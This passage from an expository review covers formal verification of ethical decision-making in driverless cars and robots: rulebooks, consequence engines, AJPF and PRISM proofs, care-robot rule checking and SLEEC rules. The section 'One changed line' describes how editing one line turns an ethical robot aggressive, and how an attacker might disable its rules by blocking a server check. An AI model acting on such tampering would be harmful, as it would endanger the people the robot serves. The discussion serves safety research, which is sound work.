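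The levels used by Halder and colleagues, by contrast, hide small differences between two violations unless the violations fall in different levels. But level 0 contains only exact compliance, so a trajectory that strays one millimetre over the lane boundary is a full level worse than one that touches it, and that difference overrides every lower-priority rule. A designer who wanted to ignore trivial differences both between violations and between violation and compliance would need a threshold as well as levels.

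Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks also handle uncertainty. Each rule has a risk measure, which turns the possible violations and their probabilities into one number. In the main example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can carry on, slow gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre sideways out of its lane. Avoiding collisions ranks first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort. If the car carries on, the chance of hitting someone is 1 in 1,000. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 in 100 because some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, but any impact would be slower.

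Each of the four options is best under some standard. The table gives one standard for each:

| Acceptable collision risk | Acceptable lane deviation | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at most 0.001 | None | Carry on |
| Probability below 0.001 | None | Brake to a stop |
| Probability below 0.001 | 1 metre | Move sideways |
| Worst-case impact speed of at most 14 m/s | None | Slow gently |

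The last standard is poor because it ignores how likely a collision is. It therefore selects the option that makes a collision ten times as likely as carrying on would. Moving sideways looks good partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn mentions a real case in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the rules and priorities on safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers should settle the rest. They illustrate why with an experiment in which two simulated vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car and too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left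 more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and a designer could then add the risk measures and thresholds. In the pedestrian example, though, the order of the rules stays the same, and the risk measures and thresholds alone determine what the car does. A regulator who fixed only the order would let the manufacturer decide how the car behaves in that case.

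The choice of levels matters in the same way. Halder and colleagues record only whether a collision occurs, although they note that other divisions are possible. If every trajectory led to a collision, a gentle bump and a full-speed crash would tie on that rule, and the planner in the three-rule example would choose whichever trajectory made more progress. The energy measure that Censi and colleagues suggest avoids this.

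### Finding the least violation

Halder and colleagues prove that the total ranks trajectories correctly, but not that the car will find the best one. To find a low total, their solver tries random variations in steering and acceleration and shifts its search towards the better ones. It runs for 20 rounds, starting with 1,000 samples per round and ending with 100. In theory the search converges on the best trajectory, but they acknowledge that a finite number of samples cannot guarantee this.

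They measured the shortfall on 10,000 simple problems for which they could calculate the true optimum. A baseline solver found it in 63.17% of cases. The improved solver did better than the baseline in another 28.92%, so it missed the optimum in at least about 8%. Its totals averaged only 0.26% above the optimum, but the highest-ranked rules dominate the total, so there could still be large errors on low-ranked rules.

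The driving scenarios give more direct evidence. Halder and colleagues ran five other solvers with about the same number of samples. The strongest, Frenetix, found a lower total violation than their planner in about 26% of the 1,750 scenarios, so their planner missed the least violation in at least those cases.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes how far from optimal its answer might be. The algorithm treats each policy for the car as a point in a space of adjustable parameters, divides this space into boxes, and evaluates the policy at the centre of each box. It requires a known limit on how fast each rule's risk can change as the policy changes.

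Suppose the policy at the centre of a box has a risk of 4, the risk changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no point in the box is more than 0.5 from the centre. Every policy in the box then has a risk between 3 and 5. If the algorithm already has a policy with a risk of 2.5, it can discard the whole box. Otherwise it may split the box and repeat the calculation on the smaller pieces. When time runs out, it returns the best policy it has found and a gap for each priority level. Wongpiromsarn proves that, however early the search stops, the returned policy's violation of each rule exceeds the optimal policy's by at most the corresponding gap.

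The guarantee holds only if risk changes no faster than the designer assumed. Otherwise, the algorithm may discard a box that contains the best policy. Greater precision also requires much more computation when a policy has many parameters, since halving every side of a ten-dimensional box produces 1,024 smaller boxes.

Halder and colleagues use their planner only after an ordinary planner has failed to satisfy every rule and, where the car has a repair program, that has failed too. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks rules on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre designed at least to avoid a collision. The approval step can be much simpler than the planner's search, because it requires checking only one trajectory, not proving that no better one exists.

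## Can a robot that predicts harm be proved to prevent it?

People labelled the Ethan aircraft agent's plans with possible harms by hand. A robot can instead predict the harms itself by simulating each available action. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a component that does this, called a consequence engine, and tested it on small wheeled robots. Later studies proved that engines of this kind choose correctly among the outcomes they predict, but it is much harder to prove that nobody gets hurt.

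### Simulate, score and filter

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It starts from the current positions of the robot and any people nearby, simulates each of the robot's possible next actions, and scores the resulting danger to the robot and to each person. In Winfield and colleagues' example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means falling into the hole.

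| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

A short rule then filters the actions. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into the person, which keeps them out of the hole.

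The rule can fail to protect the robot when the only danger to the person is that the robot might run into them. Some actions are then less safe for the person than others, so the "otherwise" branch applies. That branch allows any action that leaves the person unharmed, even one that drives the robot into the hole. The version that researchers later verified closes this gap by filtering the remaining actions again for the robot's own safety.

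### Robots rescuing robots

Winfield and colleagues used a second small robot as a stand-in for the person and marked out a virtual hole 60 cm square. A tracking system gave the rescuing robot both robots' positions, but the stand-in could not detect the hole. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, looking 10 seconds ahead. It assumed that the stand-in would continue in a straight line at its current speed.

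The robot could not hold anyone back, so it drove close enough to trigger the stand-in's own obstacle avoidance, which turned the stand-in away from the hole. This worked in every run with one stand-in.

When two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. It therefore saved neither in about 14 runs. In one of those runs, the engine favoured neither stand-in, and the robot tried to reach both until it was too late to reach either. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same time and place, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

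They chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Whom to save may well be an ethical question. But it is hard to see an ethical objection to making the robot stick with its first choice, even a random one, which would probably have saved someone in many of the failed runs.

### The proof on a five-by-five grid

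Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to verify the engine with AJPF. The original engine was a Python program controlling robots in continuous space, but AJPF needs Java code and a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares.

The hole is in the central square, and the robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, while each person has an even chance of moving towards the hole. The engine keeps the actions that are least dangerous for people, then narrows these to the least dangerous for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

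AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no person ever falls into the hole, because sometimes a person does. In some situations the hole lies directly between the robot and a person in danger, so the robot would fall in before reaching the person.

Dennis and colleagues then looked for a weaker property that did hold. They made the environment report when a person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that person. These reports had no effect on the robot's behaviour, but AJPF could refer to them. For person 1, the property is:

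```
□((B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1)) → □¬B fallen(h1))
```

Whenever the robot believes that person 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never afterwards believes that they have fallen in. (The published formula closes its first bracket too early. Read literally, it covers only runs in which the person is in danger and reachable at every moment.)

AJPF verified the same property for person 2. This was unexpected because the robot should have to abandon one of the people if both approach the hole together. But whenever they did, the hole blocked the robot's way to person 2, and the property applies only when the robot has a safe path.

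Dennis and colleagues exported the model to the probabilistic model checker PRISM and found that person 1 never falls in, while person 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875 (exactly 23/32). The only chance events in the model are the people's moves, which have even odds.

The robot's first move determines who falls, and that move comes from ordinary route selection, outside the ethical component. The hole blocks the robot from reaching its goal in one step, and the robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until they have moved at least once. It therefore begins by going to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole lies between it and person 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among safe squares equally far from the hole.

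The engine could not have allowed for this because it simulates only one action at a time. It cannot reject a move for leaving only bad options. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) similarly criticises consequence engines, which it says judge single actions or short plans. It proposes assessing whole trajectories and keeping a running total of how far the machine has deviated from acceptable behaviour. A total of past deviations alone would not have kept the robot out of the corner, because going there broke no rule.

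The grid model also predicts the physical robots' behaviour poorly. In the model, the robot always saves at least one person and saves both about 28% of the time. In the laboratory, it saved at least one 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude grid, which the robot can cross in one step. The people in the model also move at random, while their stand-ins in the laboratory moved steadily towards the hole.

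### Checking the filter without a world

Dennis and colleagues next removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions and let AJPF attach any combination of four outcomes to each: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action has 16 possible sets of outcomes, so four actions have 65,536 combinations.

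AJPF proved that if the engine selects an action predicted to drop a person into the hole, every other action is predicted to do so too. If it selects an action that drops the robot into the hole, every alternative would either do the same or harm a person.

These results are more general than the ones from the grid because they hold for any layout and any simulator, including one whose predictions are wrong.

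AJPF did not examine harm to several people, because in this check an outcome could occur only once per action. This gap matters because the engine adds up the scores for everyone of the same type. With the scores from the 2014 example, three people in low-speed collisions would total 12 and one person in the hole would total 10. The engine would therefore let the one person fall, which Ethan's strict ranking would not allow.

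Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a fault in the opposite direction. The engine considers all harm to people before any harm to the robot, so the robot cannot move slightly too close to someone even to avoid its own destruction.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the idea to a humanoid robot that ranked its options by Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these, a robot must:

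1. not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm;
2. obey human orders, unless this conflicts with the first law;
3. protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

Bremner and colleagues chose the laws as a test code because they are simple and well known. One shortcoming of the laws is that they do not determine whom the robot should save when two people are in danger and it can save only one.

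The robot's ethical layer sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into movements. It has four modules:

- The simulation module predicts the result of each proposed task.
- The decision module compares the results and selects a task.
- The planner module suggests new tasks when every proposed one would leave a person too close to danger.
- The "ethical black box" records the predictions, comparisons and choices, so that people can examine them later.

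The planner module lets the robot act when a veto would not be enough. The 2014 robot did this by evaluating a whole grid of destinations, which would be impractical in a larger or more complicated place. The planner instead suggests three points where the robot could intercept the person on their predicted path.

The decision module compares tasks one law at a time, using thresholds. If two tasks both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger, they tie on the first law, and the second law decides. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes an earlier version of the layer, which combined its measurements into a single score. Bremner and colleagues abandoned the score because it was hard for people to interpret and gave the model checker too many possible values to search.

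They tested the layer with two NAO robots, one standing in for a person, in an arena containing a "dangerous" object and a safe one. The stand-in walked at about 2 cm a second and the ethical robot at about 4.

| Stand-in | Ethical robot's objective | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Stands still | Dangerous object, under orders | Went to the dangerous object |
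| Walks towards danger | Safe object | Intercepted the stand-in, then went to the safe object |
| Walks towards danger | Dangerous object, under orders | Intercepted the stand-in, then obeyed the order |
| Walks towards danger, with an extra rule in force | Safe object | Intercepted the stand-in nearer the danger, then went to the safe object |

Bremner and colleagues report only one representative trial of each experiment, so they give no success rate to compare with the 58% from 2014. The robot also treated a stationary person as safe, so it walked away once the person's stand-in had stopped. If a real person had only paused, the robot would have had to come back.

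The extra rule in the last experiment ranks below all three of Asimov's laws. It favours points where the robot would wait longer for the person, since arriving early leaves room for prediction errors. To make the rule work in such a small arena, Bremner and colleagues reduced the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The robot then intercepted the stand-in more cleanly, but much closer to the dangerous object. The laws stayed the same throughout, and the threshold determined how close to danger the robot would let a person come.

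### Two tasks, three tasks and five

To verify the decision module, Bremner and colleagues translated it automatically from Python into a form that AJPF could check. AJPF therefore examined a model of the program, whereas it can check Gwendolen agents directly. The environment supplied every possible result of each comparison: one task is better, the other is better, or they tie. With two tasks, t₁ and t₂, the properties are, in simplified notation:

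```
1.  □(B current(t₁) → ¬saferForHuman(t₂, t₁))
2.  □(B current(t₁) ∧ closerToOrder(t₂, t₁)
        → saferForHuman(t₁, t₂))
3.  □(B current(t₁) ∧ saferForRobot(t₂, t₁)
        → saferForHuman(t₁, t₂) ∨ closerToOrder(t₁, t₂))
```

Here saferForHuman(t₂, t₁) means that t₂ is better than t₁ for the person, after accounting for the threshold. The robot never selects a task if the other one is better for the person. It selects the task that follows its orders less closely only if that task is better for the person. It selects the task that is more dangerous for itself only if that task is better for the person or follows its orders more closely.

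These versions follow Bremner and colleagues' prose explanations. Two of the printed formulas don't match those explanations. One reverses the two tasks, and the other swaps danger to the person with danger to the robot. These are probably typographical errors, but the explanations are a better starting point for repeating the check.

With two tasks, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, AJPF was still running after a week, and Bremner and colleagues stopped it.

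Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the robot always eventually selects a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. Because the comparisons in the environment were arbitrary, t₁ could beat t₂, t₂ could beat t₃, and t₃ could beat t₁. No task then beats all the others, so the robot selects none. Real distances cannot form such a loop. Once they had excluded loops from the environment, AJPF verified all the properties for three tasks. Each proof took about three days, and the three proofs based on Asimov's laws each covered 1.7 million states.

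Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner module adds three. But when the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot compared five tasks (the two objects and the three interception points). Each property based on the laws concerns only a pair of tasks, so these properties very probably hold for five as well. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the program, and AJPF did not check it.

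None of the properties requires the person to stay out of danger. Bremner and colleagues accept that no proof can guarantee the right result in an unpredictable world, and aim to show that the robot acts for the right reasons.

### Better predictions and other harms

To prevent harm, such a robot must predict what people will do. The NAO robot assumed that people walk in a straight line to an object and do not know which objects are dangerous. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) describes a richer model, in which the robot considers what a person might intend to do with each object it can see, then simulates the resulting actions.

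Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2018 that simulation is not an effective way to identify risks to people's free will, and is unlikely to be sufficient for risks to privacy within a family. They suggested that a home robot might check that a smoker knows the risks and then leave the smoker alone. The NAO robot, by contrast, would step into the path of anyone approaching danger, including someone who had decided to go there.

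Physical tests of ethical robots have been rare. *Machine Ethics*, which Winfield co-wrote, counted only five demonstrations up to that time. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), robots in some later work have also used the engine to improve their own safety and to imitate another robot's goals.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a more recent design that replaces the simulation with a small language model, trained to judge written descriptions of tasks for a simulated robot arm. If the estimated risk is too high, the arm moves to a safe position. The model classified about 73% of test descriptions correctly and missed about a third of the unacceptable ones. Its input is a sentence about the task, so its output would be the same whether or not someone was standing beside the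 arm. Moving to the safe position also only stops the arm from doing its task, which would not help a person walking towards a hole.

### One changed line

A robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this in a game with two NAO robots, one acting as the ethical robot and the other standing in for a person. The floor had two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The ethical robot knew which was correct, but the stand-in had to guess. The ethical robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button, and it assumed that the stand-in would go wherever it pointed.

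The robot scored each predicted outcome from 0 to 1 by how far a player would end up from the incorrect button. Standing on that button scored about 0.08, and standing a metre away scored almost 1. Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions of the robot by changing the one line of code that determined whose score counted.

| Version | What it maximises | If the stand-in heads for the correct button | If the stand-in heads for the incorrect button |
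|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The stand-in's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Takes the button itself and blocks the stand-in | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The negative of the stand-in's score | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots, provided that legislation prevented their misuse. But in the published version of their paper (2018), they expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that he was no longer sure the benefits outweighed the risks.

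They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about users or technicians who change the ethical settings, and above all about hackers. They think explicit ethical rules are an unusually good target because a few lines control the robot's behaviour. They suggest that a robot could check its rules with a secure server. In the 2018 proposal, a robot that fails this check continues without its ethical rules, so an attacker might be able to disable them by blocking the connection. In the 2016 proposal, a failed check disabled the whole robot, which would be dangerous for a car at speed.

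The experiment is weaker evidence for this pessimism than it first appears, because it shows what someone can do after gaining access to the code, not that ethical rules make access easier. A small change to an ordinary robot's obstacle avoidance could also make it drive at people. The aggressive robot succeeds because it can predict that the stand-in will follow its pointing. A robot with no ethical rules that made such predictions for another purpose could be misused in the same way.

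In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) see good initial reasons to build machines that can reason about ethics, but call for more research on the risks. They treat such reasoning as a means of making machines behave acceptably, so on their account it is worth adding to a car only if it makes the car behave better. Winfield continued to work in the field, co-writing the 2019 verification and joining Poulsen, Anderson and colleagues (2019) in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*.

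Formal verification offers a partial defence. The changed line is in the part of the robot that evaluates outcomes, and the 2015 and 2019 proofs cover the corresponding part of other robots. If a model checker tested the aggressive version against the rule "never choose an option that is worse for the person", it would return a counterexample. An independent inspector could therefore catch a dishonest manufacturer or a mistaken setting, if the inspector chose the properties and checked the code actually installed. The inspection would not catch a hacker who changed the line afterwards, unless the robot could detect that its code no longer matched the verified version.

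## What can be proved about care and assistive robots?

The robots in the previous section stepped into people's paths to keep them out of danger. A robot that helps someone at home mostly makes smaller decisions, such as when to give a reminder, when to interrupt and when to leave the person alone. Each decision is easy to write as an if-then rule, but it is harder to tell how dozens of these rules will interact and whether they treat the person well.

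### The fridge door is open

The University of Hertfordshire tests domestic robots in an ordinary suburban house near Hatfield, fitted with more than 50 sensors. One robot, the Care-O-bot, is a commercially available "robot butler" with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. It chooses what to do from a database of 31 behaviours, each with a condition and a list of actions. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues checked these behaviours with the NuSMV model checker.

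The behaviour in their title applies when the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted the resident. The robot drives to the living room, says "The fridge door is open!" and offers to go to the kitchen or wait. It can perform only one behaviour at a time, so each has a priority from 0 to 90. Some behaviours are interruptible, so the robot abandons them when a higher-priority behaviour becomes applicable.

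Dixon and colleagues translated the database by hand. This is slow and error-prone, but it let them keep the model small. They left out delays of a minute or less, counted an hour in 15-minute steps, and allowed any sensor to change at any moment. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and NuSMV took 6 to 12 seconds to check each of seven properties.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the resident has not been alerted, the robot eventually goes to the living room and gives the warning | Fails |
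| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge behaviour | Holds |
| If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | Fails |
| The same, if the robot also selects the kitchen behaviour | Fails |
| If the resident has been watching television and the robot has not offered to join in for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and offers | Fails |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | Holds |
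| An open fridge interrupts a trip to the kitchen, unless the tray is moving | Holds |

The first property fails because answering the doorbell has higher priority than reporting the fridge. Once the robot selects the fridge behaviour, nothing can interrupt it, so the second property holds. The trip to the kitchen can be interrupted, so it can fail even after the robot selects it.

A check can fail even when nothing is wrong with the robot. If the resident shuts the fridge while the robot is at the front door, the robot never gives the warning, so the first formula is false even though nobody needs the warning any more. A better formula would require a warning only if the fridge stays open.

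The priorities also contain a questionable choice that none of the seven properties tests. The five o'clock medicine reminder is interruptible and has priority 50, while the fridge warning has priority 60, so the warning can interrupt the reminder, although a follow-up behaviour may repeat the reminder.

### Four models of one resident

Webster, Dixon and colleagues had previously proved the kitchen and television properties for the same robot in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*. Dixon and colleagues attribute the different results to the models. In the earlier model, a simulated resident did one thing at a time, the doorbell never rang, and behaviours had no priorities or interruptions, so nothing could compete with a request to go to the kitchen.

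Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, kept the simulated resident but made it more realistic. They wrote the robot's rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, and used existing software to translate the result for the SPIN model checker. To see what a resident does, they used the house's sensors to record one person for about four and a half days, which produced a log of 569 entries, such as getting into bed or starting to prepare a hot drink.

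| Model of the resident | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among six options each hour, from noon to 9 p.m. | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 seconds |
| Repeats the first 21 hours of the log exactly | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| Chooses among 26 activities | 1.1 to 1.3 million | Under 2 minutes |
| Chooses among 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4.2 to 4.6 million | About 14 minutes |

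The last model was needed because activities overlap, as when someone takes medicine during a meal. Four properties held in all four models. Webster and colleagues argue that each model adds assurance, which is reasonable for the resident's own habits. They also point out that in a real house the doorbell could ring or a visitor could arrive, and a longer list of the resident's activities does not cover either event.

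Their medicine property is weaker than their description of it. They write that the robot will always remind the person to take medication at 5 p.m., but the formula is:

□(B time = 5pm → ◇B medicineDue)

The first belief belongs to the model's clock and the second to the robot. A robot that believed the medicine was due but never mentioned it would satisfy this property. To rule this out, the formula would have to refer to the spoken reminder, as the fridge formula refers to the spoken warning.

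The tools limit how realistic such models can be. Webster and colleagues could not check the full activity log because its translation needed more distinct names than the 255 that SPIN allows. Memory can also be a limit. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) cites a domestic assistant model that needed about 10 gigabytes of memory to check each safety property.

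A proof about a fixed set of behaviours no longer applies when someone adds a new one. According to the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the Care-O-bot has an interface that lets users build their own behaviours, and researchers have added verification support for it. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (2021), Koay, Webster and colleagues studied this problem for a home robot that both technical and non-technical people can teach.

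### From a principle to a rule

The Care-O-bot's rules describe household tasks. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a way to derive rules, known as SLEEC rules, from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Designers start with broad principles, such as privacy or respect for autonomy, and identify where the robot's abilities affect them. They write a default rule for each case, of the form "when this happens, do that". They then ask experts and the people affected where the default would be wrong, and add exceptions beginning with "unless". They repeat this until nobody raises a new concern.

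De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. Its patients have diabetes and follow a strict diet and exercise programme. The mealtime rule, slightly shortened, begins:

```
if      the patient is not ready to eat
then    remind the patient to eat
unless  the patient is asleep, in which case
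        wake them gently within 5 minutes,
        otherwise alert a nurse
unless  the patient is in REM sleep, in which case
        do not wake them, and inform a nurse
```

REM sleep is the stage in which people dream most vividly. De Sanctis and colleagues record which principles each part serves. Waking a sleeping patient helps them keep to the diet but somewhat compromises their dignity. The second exception protects their sleep but makes it somewhat harder for them to keep to the diet.

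The full rule has a third exception, which tells the robot to alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. In the logic that De Sanctis and colleagues use, an exception applies only if the default condition and all earlier exceptions apply too. The rule therefore produces these instructions for a patient who is not ready to eat:

| Patient | No risk of hypoglycaemia | At risk of hypoglycaemia |
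|---|---|---|
| Awake | Remind them to eat | Remind them to eat |
| Asleep, not in REM | Wake them within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse | Wake them within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse |
| In REM sleep | Leave them asleep and inform a nurse | Alert a nurse |

In the mealtime rule, the risk of hypoglycaemia changes the robot's behaviour only if the patient is in REM sleep. A similar exercise rule suspends the session for a physical problem only if the patient has fallen short of the expected repetitions and the robot has already encouraged them. De Sanctis and colleagues defend that order as proportionate and say that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems. The same defence may apply to the mealtime rule, but a nurse who read that rule in English would probably expect the hypoglycaemia exception to cover every patient. Putting the exception in a separate rule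 would remove the ambiguity.

### Finding faults in the rules

A checker can find some faults before the robot is built. Suppose one rule requires the robot to close the door when a patient wants privacy, and another requires it to open the door when the room reaches 26°C. The checker searches for a situation that triggers both rules and finds a patient who wants privacy in a warm room. It can detect the contradiction only if it is also given the fact that the robot cannot open and close the door at once. De Sanctis and colleagues state this as an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state.

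A redundant rule never changes what the robot has to do. If the robot must encourage any patient who complains of being tired, a second rule to encourage patients who complain of being tired while exercising is redundant. The checker can show this by searching for a situation in which only the second rule requires encouragement and finding none.

Whether a robot can meet an obligation depends on what the robot can do as well as on the rules. If the robot may need seven minutes to finish delivering another meal, it cannot always wake a patient within five. The mealtime rule covers this case by requiring the robot to alert a nurse instead. Without that fallback, a checker that compared the rule with a timed model of the robot would report a violation.

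De Sanctis and colleagues describe several tools for writing and analysing the rules. SLEEC-TK provides a language for writing them, checks them for faults and verifies a robot's design against them. LEGOS-SLEEC helps people from different professions find and repair inconsistencies in the rules. Other researchers translate the rules into classical logic or use language models to help analyse them. All these tools are used before the robot is in use, and none makes it obey the rules.

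### Enforcing the rules during operation

The system built by De Sanctis and colleagues uses runtime enforcement, which means that it checks the rules while the robot is working and intervenes when one applies. It has three main parts:

- The monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions named in the rules, such as "too warm".
- The enforcer evaluates the rules and returns the resulting obligations.
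- The executor turns each obligation into tasks, which override what the robot had planned.

The enforcer runs the same formal model that the designers checked for faults, so nobody has to translate the rules into a separate program. The rules are also separate from the robot's other software, and staff could change them for a new patient without reprogramming the robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 situations with randomly set conditions. They fed these through a small wheeled robot, while the enforcement software ran on a workstation. The system returned the expected obligations every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. In tests with artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth is unlikely to matter soon, since a set about the size of the largest published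 one they considered (39 rules) took about 15 milliseconds.

The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as written, but it is no evidence that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, under the printed rule for starting an exercise session, if a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open, unless "permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. A robot that has not yet asked would never ask, and the session would never start. The exception presumably should apply when the robot *has* already asked. Random tests would not expose this fault, because they would set "permission asked" to true in some cases without requiring the robot to have asked.

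De Sanctis and colleagues also showed the exercise rule working on ARI, a humanoid robot. That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it would not enforce the five-minute deadline in the mealtime rule.

### When a patient refuses medicine

SLEEC conditions are either true or false, but a patient's medical condition can be more or less serious. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In its example, a competent adult refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again immediately.

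The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, then converts each rating into degrees of membership in categories such as "medium" or "high". One set of rules turns these degrees into a level of risk, and another chooses the action. The robot accepts the patient's refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

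Each rule also has a certainty factor, the experts' confidence in the rule. The method multiplies this factor by the lowest degree of truth among the rule's conditions to get the conclusion's degree of truth. If "severity is high" is true to degree 0.9 and "mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 makes "risk is high" true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Dyoub and Lisi first checked the structure of the rules and found no contradictions, redundancies, circular reasoning or missing links. They then compared the rules with a reference model of expert judgement, which also included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Under the original rules, the robot would have accepted a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low, even if the long-term harm was serious. The structural check could not detect this because the rules were complete for the factors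 they did include.

After adding the missing factor, Dyoub and Lisi tested two cases against the reference. The first, described above, scored 0.72, which exceeded the required 0.70. In the second, "try again later" scored only 0.64 and failed. That calculation omits the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8, which would lower the result to about 0.51. They conclude that the model still needs correction. They had implemented only the part that calculates risk.

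The rules do not take the patient's autonomy as an input, although it helps create the dilemma. A seriously ill patient in good mental condition is classed as medium risk, so the robot will try again later, however clearly the patient has refused. The rules also set no limit on the number of attempts. A regulator could reasonably require a limit, which would be easy to verify.

### When two people need the same robot

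A robot in a public place may have to choose between people. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, describe a robot that is guiding Alice and her small child to a bathroom, urgently, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the way to a pharmacy. Both have used an app to rate how much precedence different groups deserve, from 1 to 5:

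| Give precedence to | Alice's rating | Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot negotiates on behalf of both users, putting forward one reason at a time. It starts with Bob, who is interrupting and whose reason is his age. Alice's ratings give his age a 2 and her own reasons 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects Bob's offer for her. If it then puts forward Alice's child, Bob's ratings give the child a 5 and his age a 4, so the robot accepts for him and continues to the bathroom. If the two sides cannot agree, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served. Certain emergencies bypass the negotiation.

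Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and worked out by hand what should happen when each one interrupted each of the others. The simulated robot gave the expected result in all 90 cases. In separate speed tests, a decision usually took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, including about a second to prepare to handle the second user's data.

Adding up ratings allows several lower-rated circumstances to outweigh a higher-rated one, which Ethan's strict ranking of harms prevents. By Alice's ratings, someone who is in a hurry and anxious in crowds scores 6 and outranks someone with a health condition, who scores 5. Users could also manipulate the system by giving high ratings to their own circumstances and low ratings to everyone else's. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

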